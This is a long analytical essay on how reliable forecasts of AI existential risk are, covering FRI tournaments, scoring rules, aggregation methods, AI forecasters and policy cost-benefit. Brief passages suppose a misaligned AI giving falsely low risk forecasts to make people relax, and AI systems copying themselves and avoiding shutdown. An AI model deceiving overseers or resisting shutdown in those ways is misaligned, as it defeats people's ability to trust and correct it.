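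The debate was often shallow. Astral Codex Ten quotes Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, who did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning and felt that 59 questions were too many to argue in depth. McCluskey would have preferred to focus on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. In comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, another participant recalled having a dozen teammates, mostly anonymous, who often took more than a week to give feedback.

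Other comments there point to differences in who took part. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long taken AI risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Experts who were new to the arguments for AI risk, or who found them silly, may have had little reason to stay.

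The smallest forecasts are also sensitive to how the question is asked. FRI put similar questions to several hundred members of the public, whose median for AI extinction by 2100 was 2%, between the medians of the tournament's two groups. It then showed the same people the odds of some rare events (Karger gives examples like death by lightning) and asked again. The new median was one in 30 million, or 600,000 times lower. When FRI later removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest number left on it.

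As of the 2024 interview, FRI had not repeated this test with experts or superforecasters. Both groups have more practice with probabilities, so the effect on them is probably smaller. But it would have to be far smaller for an official to treat the difference between 0.4% and 0.04% as a finding.

### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) explains how to reward forecasters today for predictions about the year 2100. The organiser divides skilled forecasters into separate groups and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast. The prize shrinks as the squared distance between the prediction and that median grows. A forecaster who believes the other group is working hard to find the truth can do no better than to do the same and report what they find.

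In their model, a forecaster cares about being right, with weight α, and about the prize, with weight π. If A is the forecaster's estimate of the truth and B is their estimate of what the others will say, the best forecast to submit is

f = (αA + πB)/(α + π)

The model assumes that everyone's information is unbiased, meaning it may be wrong in either direction but is right on average. A and B are then equal, and the forecaster submits an honest estimate.

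Reciprocal scoring did well in a randomised experiment with 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities, including COVID-19 cases and oil prices, a few weeks ahead. One group competed for prizes for accuracy. The reciprocal-scoring group competed for prizes for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group could win prizes only by lottery. On a scale where lower is better, the median error was −0.53 with accuracy prizes, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 in the control group. On a second measure, which also used the ranges people gave around their central forecasts, the accuracy group did slightly better than the reciprocal-scoring group.

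The experiment can't show whether reciprocal scoring works when everybody shares an error. Suppose the true risk is 10%, but both groups say 1% because they share a mistaken assumption. Forecasters who say 1% earn the full prize, and anyone who has worked out the right answer loses money by reporting it.

Karger and colleagues propose large teams as a remedy for cases where one forecaster has found something that the others have missed. If each of the 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same information, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This works for a news article in an obscure language, but not for an argument that everyone has heard and most people wrongly reject.

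In the 2022 tournament, the people who were best at predicting others' answers gave lower risk estimates. The median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts (only five people). Nobody has shown that people who are better at predicting opinions are also better at predicting the distant future, so we don't know whether these figures deserve extra weight. Hadshar also points out that superforecasters scored better only because they were better at predicting each other. They are a small community that has spent years discussing forecasts together.

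In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) add that people who strongly believed in AI risk overestimated how high others' long-range forecasts would be. They think participants may have been looking for evidence that confirmed their views, which is easier when no result will prove them wrong for decades. But people can misjudge others' opinions without misjudging AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute later found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on the tournament's short-run questions.

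### A longer argument between 22 people

If shallow debate had caused the disagreement, a better debate should have reduced it. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023 with the worried and sceptical groups mentioned earlier. All 11 worried participants were experts, while nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read background papers, argued online and held video calls. Most spent between 25 and 100 hours on the project, and the median was 80 hours for the sceptics and 31 for the worried group. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

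The two groups still disagreed. The sceptics' median for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many of those who changed their forecasts said the arguments in the project weren't the reason. Karger says there is no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement.

This is strong evidence that neither side had simply failed to hear the other's arguments. It is weaker evidence about people in general, because FRI chose participants who disagreed strongly, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, helped find the worried ones. People with less settled views might have changed them more.

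The two sides disagreed partly because they started from different assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from what has happened when a more intelligent species arrived, as when humans reached new continents and many large mammals died out. In the online discussion of the results, one reader thought the worried side needed longer arguments only because it was predicting a break with the past. Another replied that this doesn't make long arguments about the future any more reliable. Both points are fair, and together they explain why the sceptics said demonstrations would persuade them more than arguments.

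### Finding and scoring cruxes

The 22 participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their forecasts. They proposed events that would mostly be settled by 2030, gave each a probability, and stated what their forecast of catastrophe would become if the event happened and if it didn't.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, but said that such a finding would raise their estimate of existential risk from 0.1% to 1%. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress were poor cruxes, although people often argue about them. The worried group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and AI systems seen to be seeking power.

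One of FRI's two scores for a crux is its value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their own forecast, in either direction. The METR question scores low for the sceptics despite the tenfold jump, because they think that jump has only a 1% chance. FRI compares the score with that of an imaginary oracle who reveals whether AI causes the catastrophe. For at least half the people in each group, some question was at least 5–10% as informative as the oracle.

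The second score, the value of discrimination, measures how much the answer should narrow the gap between two people's forecasts. The median pair of forecasters differed by 22.7 percentage points, and FRI expected one of the top cruxes to close about 1.2 points of that gap, or roughly 5%, by 2030.

A simple example shows why that number is so small. Suppose a worried forecaster at 20% thinks the METR finding has a 50% chance, and would move to 24% if it came and 16% if it didn't, which still averages 20%, as Bayes' rule requires. The sceptic starts at 0.1% and would move to 1% or to about 0.09%. The worried forecaster should then expect the gap between them to shrink only from 19.9 points to 19.5, while the sceptic should expect it to shrink to 16. Each expects nearly all of the change to come from the other's forecast. If METR does find the dangerous abilities, both forecasts rise but the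 gap widens to 23 points, so the answer to a very informative question can leave people further apart.

Forecasts on single questions also don't show how events build on each other. In its project on conditional trees, FRI asks experts which early event would most change their forecast of catastrophe. It then asks the same question twice more, first assuming the event has happened and then assuming it hasn't. The answers form a branching diagram with a probability on each branch. One path might run from "an AI system copies itself onto outside servers by 2028" to "governments respond with a licensing law by 2030", and then to the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

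For its 2024 report on the method, FRI interviewed 21 AI experts and then asked superforecasters how much they would learn from the answers to the resulting questions. The questions that would be settled by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. This measure relies on people knowing in advance how they would react to news, which they often don't. FRI could test this using the break-ins of summer 2026, which resemble the demonstrations that sceptics said would change their views. It could ask the same 22 people for new forecasts and compare these with how they had predicted they would react.

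### Combining forecasts that disagree

Suppose five forecasters put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. The median is 5%, and the mean is 15.2%. A third method converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability. The odds are 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.25 and 1, and their geometric mean is 0.042, which gives a probability of 4.0%.

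Changing one answer shows what each method is sensitive to.

| Method | Original five | Lowest becomes 0.0001% | Highest becomes 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean | 15.2% | 15.2% | 25.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.0% | 1.0% | 9.6% |

The mean is right for someone who thinks that exactly one of the five forecasters has the correct probability and has no idea which. The chance of catastrophe is then the sum of one-fifth of each forecast. The mean hardly changes when a sceptic goes from very sure to extremely sure that there will be no catastrophe, which is reasonable when one worried forecaster in five could be right. But one person can raise the mean by up to 20 percentage points by exaggerating their forecast.

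The geometric mean of odds suits forecasters who all have a good record and have each weighed the evidence carefully, since it gives substantial weight to the difference between 0.1% and 0.01%. It also fits Bayes' rule. If all five forecasters learn of an incident with a likelihood ratio of 3, their combined odds triple, and the combined forecast goes from 4.0% to 11.2% whether they update before or after combining. With the arithmetic mean, the order matters, because updating first gives 27% and combining first gives 35%. But a single forecast of 0% makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the others think, and careless or showy answers near zero can also pull it far down.

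The median is the safest choice when some answers may be careless or dishonest, as in a large survey. But it ignores how far the forecasts on either side are from it. If the two worried forecasters had said 6% instead of 20% and 50%, the median would still be 5%, although the case for expensive precautions would be much weaker.

The two groups in FRI's 22-person project had final medians of 0.12% and 20%. The mean of these is 10.1%, about six times the geometric mean of odds, which is 1.7%. Because the method of averaging matters this much, a government that receives a combined forecast should ask for the individual ones too. If it must use one number to decide how much to spend, and can't tell which group is right, the mean is easier to defend, because the expected damage depends on the average probability.

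None of these methods can produce a forecast more extreme than the most extreme individual forecast, though the evidence sometimes justifies one. Suppose two doctors each start at 50% on a diagnosis and reach 70% after different, independent tests. Together, the tests give odds of (7/3)², a probability of about 84%. Forecasters of AI catastrophe mostly read the same papers, so there is little reason to push their combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%.

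The accuracy of a combined forecast also depends on whose forecasts are included. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a contest between professional forecasters and AI forecasting programs on Metaculus, a forecasting website. A team of the ten best programs finished 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, while a team of all 274 finished 12.08 points behind. Organisers can pick the best programs because the questions resolve within months, but nobody has a record of forecasting human extinction that organisers could use to choose forecasters for that question.

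### Interest rates as a forecast

Investors also combine their expectations, through prices, and they lose money when they are wrong. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that real interest rates, which are rates after inflation, contain a forecast about AI. People save less if they expect to be much richer later, because an extra dollar will then matter less to them. They also save less if they expect to be dead. Either way, borrowers have to offer more to attract savings. In a standard model the real rate is roughly

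r = ρ + γg + h

where ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth of consumption, γ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and h is the yearly chance that everybody dies. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and growth at 2%, the rate is 3%. If people expected AI to raise growth to 10%, it would be 11%. If they expected growth of 2% and a 5% yearly chance of extinction, it would be 8%.

Long-term real interest rates in the United States were below 2% at the time. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from this that markets did not expect AI to transform the world, for better or worse, in the next few decades. Anyone who disagreed could bet on rates rising.

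That bet is hard to make. A trader who expects extinction in 2035 can't collect winnings afterwards, and profits only if other investors become frightened first. The trader could instead borrow heavily and spend the money now, but few banks lend on those terms. Prices could therefore stay wrong for years even if some investors were sure of the danger. Prediction markets have the same problem more directly, because a contract that pays a dollar if humanity dies out is worthless to its owner.

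Interest rates also respond to many other things, including government borrowing, ageing populations and central banks. AI itself could push them either way, because companies that borrow to build data centres raise rates, while workers who fear for their jobs may save more and lower them. Expectations of high growth and of extinction both raise rates, so a rise would not show which one investors expected. Rates might also fail to signal the danger of a future in which people live comfortably under AI rule.

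Interest rates are also too coarse a signal to test most of the disputed forecasts. A 3% chance of extinction spread over 78 years, as the AI experts forecast in 2022, adds about 0.04 percentage points to the yearly interest rate, and the superforecasters' 0.38% adds about 0.005. Long-term rates often move by more than that in a day. But if investors generally believed in a 10% chance of everyone dying within a year, lenders would want about 11 points of extra interest on a one-year loan, because they would expect to be alive to use the repayment in only 90% of cases. Low short-term rates are therefore good evidence that most investors don't expect imminent extinction, though they are weak evidence that investors have thought carefully about the question.

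### AI systems as forecasters

A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. AI systems now give forecasts of similar quality on ordinary questions in much less time. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several language models. The comparison is indirect because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to adjust statistically for differences between the questions they and the AI systems answered.

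Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the result. The company sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objections are sensible. Some of the benchmark's harder questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, need little more than a good database to answer. The company also asks whether the top systems are forecasting or mostly copying prices from prediction markets.

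One advantage of the Metaculus contest is that people and programs answer the same questions at the same time. The professionals beat the best programs by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus put the gap at 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual program. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) revised his view from a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He found AI agents holding five of the top ten places in another Metaculus competition, though he works with one of the companies that make them.

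Governments mostly need answers to harder questions, such as whether a licensing law would reduce the risk. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary questions when FRI tested them about a year earlier. The specialists Alexander spoke to expect gradual improvement and think the systems are still behind top superforecasters.

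Causal forecasts are even harder, because we can't observe what happens both with and without a decision. A program could try to isolate a law's effect by forecasting outcomes with and without it for every combination of ten other yes-or-no factors. That takes 2,048 forecasts, which would exhaust a person but is easy for a machine. At least one company sells something like this, though nobody has published a study of how well it works. FRI is testing the idea in Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision, play it out many times and compare the decision's actual effect with the forecast.

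AI systems have so far shown no special insight into their own field. Alexander notes that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress year after year. AI forecasts of misalignment also have a weakness that human ones lack, because a misaligned system that wanted people to relax would have a reason to report a low risk. A good record on elections and oil prices would not rule this out, since the system could be accurate on every question people can check and still mislead them about misalignment.

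## Checking how far a forecast can be trusted

Human forecasters have less reason than a misaligned AI system to mislead anyone, but they too can be right about every question people can check and wrong about catastrophe. People can test forecasters by comparing their old forecasts with what happened. *The knowability of the future*, a study of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms, found that events happened about as often as the forecasts implied. However, EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) notes that forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically too high or too low. Those forecasts covered periods of hours to years, while the disputed forecasts about AI run as far as 2100, and very few people have tested forecasts over such long periods.

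### Looking 10 to 25 years ahead

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for the track record of forecasts covering ten years or more, and could learn little from it. Many were too vague to score. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected "general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases" by 2000, which could mean one universal vaccine or the wide use of several ordinary ones. Others were precise, such as a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 (it reached about 370). But forecasters seldom gave probabilities, so someone who was right half the time might have been well calibrated or badly overconfident. They also seldom compared their forecasts with a simple rule, such as continuing the trend, so it is hard to know whether the correct ones were difficult to make. As far as Muehlhauser could tell,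 the organisers of even the best-known exercises never checked the results.

One exercise avoided most of these problems. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose later tournaments identified the first superforecasters, asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 about a list of countries that might plausibly build nuclear weapons. They estimated the chance that each would become a declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast 40 possible secessions and border changes. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored the answers once the last deadline had passed in 2022. These are the average Brier scores for the 25-year forecasts, where lower is better:

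| Forecast | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists in the subject | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Other forecasters | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| The base rate for every case | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| "No change" for every case | 0.12 | 0.23 |

The base rate in the third row is how often change happened over the 25 years. Nobody could have known it in advance, so beating it took skill. The nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to declare and test weapons and 9% to those that didn't, while the other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. But specialists in borders did no better than anyone else. It would have been hard to say beforehand that expertise would help with nuclear weapons and not with borders.

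The evidence for long-range skill is real but narrow. The specialists' lead depends heavily on India, Pakistan and North Korea, the only countries whose nuclear status changed. Tetlock and colleagues admit that they chose slow-moving subjects in a calm period to give forecasters a chance of success. The answer form also had no option between 0% and 10%, and 65% of all answers were zero. Somebody who believed in a 3% risk had to round it down to zero, so the study can't test the small probabilities that people debate about AI.

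The closest parallel to an AI catastrophe in the study by Tetlock and colleagues is nuclear war. In 1997, the nuclear specialists gave an average 11% chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and the other forecasters gave 18%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. If somebody had used one by 2007, the specialists would have scored worse. Tetlock and colleagues point out that history ran only once, so the true risk may have been 5% a year or a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, there would have been a 28% chance of 25 years without a nuclear war.

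### How well people have forecast AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament on existential risk had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. Three are about scores on standard language model tests, and the fourth is about gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

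| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters' forecasts were less accurate. The same advances in language models produced all four outcomes, so they should not be counted as four separate pieces of evidence that the experts understand AI better. If they amount to a single surprise, the evidence favours the experts by only about 3 to 1. Multiplying the four probabilities in each column makes the experts' result about 65 times as high, but that would be the strength of the evidence only if the outcomes were independent.

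The same people overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024, so they did not underestimate technology in general. The median superforecaster expected 0.32 million tonnes and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million.

Forecasters had made similar errors about AI in earlier contests. Sarma and colleagues describe one that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked from 2021 to 2023, in which superforecasters underestimated AI test scores by more than the other forecasters did. Machine-learning researchers improved in the second year, while the superforecasters kept guessing too low. However, Open Philanthropy (2023) found no clear bias across 69 Metaculus questions about AI, most of which came due before or very soon after ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated the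 growth of computing power and the number of research papers.

Forecasters who start out expecting rapid progress have done better. Epoch AI scored a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes.

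| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
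| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The survey's forecasters were close on two of the four benchmarks, slightly too high on software and much too low on hacking. The FrontierMath forecast was easier than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the record to 24% soon after the survey opened. The largest error was on revenue, which was nearly twice the forecast, even though the group was more bullish than almost anyone else. Part of that error arose because the survey gave an outdated starting figure for OpenAI. Epoch AI calculates that a better figure would have raised the forecast to perhaps $19 billion, which is still far too low.

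Later forecasts by other people were further off. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviews 18 months of predictions. As a member of FRI's expert panel in August 2025, Todd predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists predicted. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd thinks one mistake was to treat every percentage point as an equal step, when going from 2% to 4% can be as large an advance as going from 10% to 20%. Another was to expect the faster progress since 2024 to fade.

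Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it too. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months. This is a less systematic test than a tournament because Todd chose which forecasts to review. The review also found that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have had little effect on GDP or employment by now.

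According to Todd, events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, making it one of the more accurate forecasts, though its revenue figures were too low. It predicted that the leading company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The scenario, published in April 2025, has its dangerous system, Agent-4, arriving 29 months later. At 70–90% of that pace, such a system would arrive between December 2027 and September 2028.

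That calculation assumes that the ratio will hold once AI rapidly speeds up its own research. So far, only the earlier part of the scenario can be compared with real events, and that part mostly extended existing trends. A forecaster can get those trends right without knowing whether the speedup will happen, and the scenario's most alarming events depend on it.

### A famous mathematics problem

Forecasters' largest miss was in mathematics. In 2024, AI Impacts asked AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd gives the median answer as about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the median expert on FRI's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Alexander reports that even in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance of a solution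 that year.

Todd writes that AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow, and that OpenAI published the solution in September 2026. Formal validation could take several years, so a forecasting question that requires an accepted proof may stay open for some time.

If the solution holds up, it came 28 years before the researchers' median date of 2054, though that median doesn't rule out 2026. If the researchers thought a solution was equally likely in every year until it happened, a 50% chance over 30 years is 2.3% a year, or about 4.5% within two years. This is close to the 5% that forecasters gave in summer 2026. Events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, so bad luck would be a fair explanation if this were the only miss. Bad luck is less convincing when so many forecasts of AI's abilities have missed in the same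 direction. Todd, who had given a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027, reports that by October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Milestones with distant deadlines can make good forecasters seem to underestimate the pace of progress. Suppose perfectly calibrated forecasters give each of 100 milestones a 50% chance of happening by 2040, and ten have happened by 2026. The other 90 questions are still open because none can resolve "no" before 2040. Anyone who scores only the resolved questions will find that all ten milestones happened, and will conclude that the forecasters should have said 100% instead of 50%.

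*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) shows this effect in 435,259 real forecasts on 2,018 Metaculus questions. Only 1.7% of the questions had resolved before a deadline that was still in the future, but including them visibly changed how well calibrated the forecasters appeared. The remedy is to leave out every question whose deadline hasn't passed, even if it has already resolved.

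The Olympiad question in the 2022 tournament asked for the year in which AI would win gold, so it would still be open if AI had failed. Including it biases the results toward fast progress. Without it, the average probability given to the actual outcomes rises to 12.2% for superforecasters and 30.0% for experts. Both groups still seem to have underestimated the speed of AI progress, so the bias explains only a small part of their error.

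### From capabilities to catastrophe

Ideally, a government could find the people with the best short-range record and adopt their view of the long-range risk. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, expected this to be difficult because feedback comes slowly and early events that can stand in for the distant outcome are hard to find. The Forecasting Research Institute has since tested the approach on the tournament's 38 resolved questions. Participants' accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with their forecasts of existential risk from AI or any other threat.

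On all 38 questions together, the two groups were about equally accurate, so their scores can't be used to choose between the worried and the sceptical. One side may still be more likely to be right, since many of the questions were about subjects like hydrogen prices, not AI. The four AI questions alone favour the domain experts, and with them the higher estimate of extinction risk, but four related questions are weak evidence for choosing between 3% and 0.38%.

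Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but there is only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. A rule that always predicts no change gets a perfect score on every rare disaster until one occurs. Losing to it on questions where little changed is therefore only weak evidence of poor forecasting, and the rule's 0% chance of an AI catastrophe is not a serious estimate.

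Forecasters' underestimates of AI progress only partly support the common argument that they must also have underestimated its dangers. Benchmark results bear mostly on when capable systems will arrive, not on the chance of disaster once they have. Assuming AGI by 2070 raised the tournament superforecasters' median for extinction only from 0.225% to 1%, compared with 6% for the AI experts. So a superforecaster who concedes being wrong only about the timing should multiply their estimate by four or five. Most of the remaining gap is about what happens after AGI arrives, and benchmark results provide almost no evidence about that.

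We can't tell who is right about AGI from how well they forecast benchmark scores. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 forecast the scores no more accurately than those who expected it later. People who expect the same scores next year can still disagree about how much those scores matter.

A few resolved questions are closer to actual harm. The median respondent in that survey gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high" by the end of 2025, and the company did. Epoch AI thinks many respondents had doubted that models could help people without expert training very much. The rating was OpenAI's own judgement, and it concerns misuse more than misalignment, but it is better evidence about danger than a mathematics score. Respondents also expected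 public concern about technology to rise far more that year than it did. Anyone who had counted on public alarm to bring in safeguards would therefore have underestimated the risk.

### What quiet years can show

Suppose one forecaster says the risk of an AI catastrophe is 0.1% a year and another says 1%. Twenty years without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence about which is right. The chance of such a period is 0.999²⁰, or 98%, if the first forecaster is right and 0.99²⁰, or 82%, if the second is. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2 to 1 in favour of the lower forecast. An official who initially thought the two equally credible would then give the first forecaster a 55% chance of being right.

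For the evidence to favour 0.1% by 10 to 1, the number of quiet years has to be

n = ln 10 / ln(0.999/0.99) ≈ 254

A single catastrophe in any of those years would favour the 1% forecaster by 10 to 1, enough to cancel the evidence from all 254 years. Nobody could use that result if the catastrophe were extinction.

Bolder forecasts are only slightly easier to test. Christiano's 10% for the coming year is ten times as high as a 1% forecast, yet one year without a catastrophe would favour the lower figure by only 1.1 to 1. If someone forecast a 10% risk every year, it would take 24 such years to favour 1% by 10 to 1. If the coming year passes without a catastrophe, critics will therefore have hardly any evidence that Christiano was wrong.

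Forecasts of smaller disasters can be checked sooner because smaller disasters happen more often. If one person puts the yearly chance of an AI accident that kills 50 people at 5% and another puts it at 20%, about 13 years without one would be enough to favour the lower forecast by 10 to 1. But the more accurate forecaster would have shown skill only at predicting accidents of that kind. A low accident rate would also be misleading if, as Christiano warned, good control of small failures leaves people without a warning before the worst one.

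### Whether the probabilities are too unreliable for policy

Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should disregard these forecasts altogether. They say that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that nobody can justify any particular figure. They don't object in principle to giving a probability to a unique event.

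A forecaster could justify a probability with past cases, as a car insurer does. There are no past cases of AI takeover, and Narayanan and Kapoor think substitutes such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution are no guide to whether people will lose control of a superintelligent machine. A reliable theory could take the place of past cases. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid catastrophe, although no human has seen one, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to work out how large an impact would have to be. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress or of governments. Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have only their own judgement, which people might trust if the forecaster has a good record. But a good record on one kind of question, such as who will win an election, wouldn't persuade people to trust the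 same forecaster on a very different kind, such as whether aliens will land next year.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that ordinary scoring can't be used to identify people who exaggerate tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. The other forecaster's Brier score is better by only about 0.0000003 points per question on average. If the two answer different questions, it takes about a trillion questions to be fairly confident that the better forecaster will get the better score.

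That number depends heavily on the set-up. If both forecasters answer the same questions, their scores differ only on events with a true chance below 1%, and around 80,000 questions are enough. Large exaggerations take even fewer questions to detect. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of about 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly, none will happen, but if 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance of that. Organisers can therefore find out whether someone habitually exaggerates rare risks, but not whether that person is exaggerating this particular one. So Narayanan and Kapoor's point about aliens still holds, even though their arithmetic proves less than they suggest.

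Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and forecasting attracts people who already worry about existential risk. Some scoring rules also penalize a forecaster far more for saying 0% about something that happens than for saying 1% about something that doesn't. These suspicions are reasonable, but reasons for overestimation can't show whether the forecasts are too high overall unless they are weighed against reasons for underestimation. Narayanan and Kapoor set those aside because, they say, people who want restrictions carry the burden of proof. When the tournament's first questions resolved, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and the experts were closer on AI. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's case for trusting superforecasters over AI experts, which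 relies on the premise that subject experts usually forecast worse.

One reader replied beneath the essay that uncertainty is a problem for both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably *increase* existential risk, but it is hard to see how they can know this if nobody can estimate the risk. They recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asks why governments shouldn't also require policies to do good if the risk is high.

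A government that refuses to put a number on the risk still makes an implicit forecast when it decides on a policy. Suppose a safety law would cost $10 billion and cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by a tenth. The law is worth its cost if the chance of disaster is above 1%, because a tenth of 1% of $10 trillion is $10 billion. Ministers who reject the law as too expensive are acting as though the chance is below 1%. They have made a forecast without giving reasons for it, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to other people's forecasts.

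Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is that policy isn't only a matter of costs and benefits. They think the state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and a ban on releasing open AI models would impose definite losses on particular people for a speculative gain. This is a serious objection to drastic measures, but governments don't always put the burden of proof on those who want a restriction. Drug regulators, for example, keep a medicine off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe. The objection has much less force against cheap measures that restrict hardly anyone, such as paying for better tests or requiring companies to report incidents.

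Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can justify a forecast of 3% over one of 6%. Many decisions don't need that precision, because an official only has to know whether the risk is above or below the level at which a measure becomes worthwhile. In the example that level is 1%, so forecasts of 2% and 20% lead to the same choice. The choice is harder when serious forecasters disagree about which side of the level the risk is on. In FRI's 22-person project, the sceptics ended at 0.12% and the worried group at 20%, so the two groups would vote differently on the $10 billion law. Ministers can't yet use past accuracy to decide which group to follow.

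## Weighing the cost of acting now against the cost of waiting

Ministers who can't tell whether the sceptics or the worried forecasters are right still have to set a budget and decide whether to slow AI development. Economists have a standard way to put a monetary value on a risk of death, and even a 1% risk gives a very large sum. Whether a government should spend that sum depends on how much risk the money would remove and whether the policy would take effect before the danger arrives.

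### What a 1% risk of death is worth

US agencies value a life at about $10 million, a figure based largely on wages in dangerous jobs. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying at work that year, 10,000 of them together receive an extra $10 million a year for one expected death.

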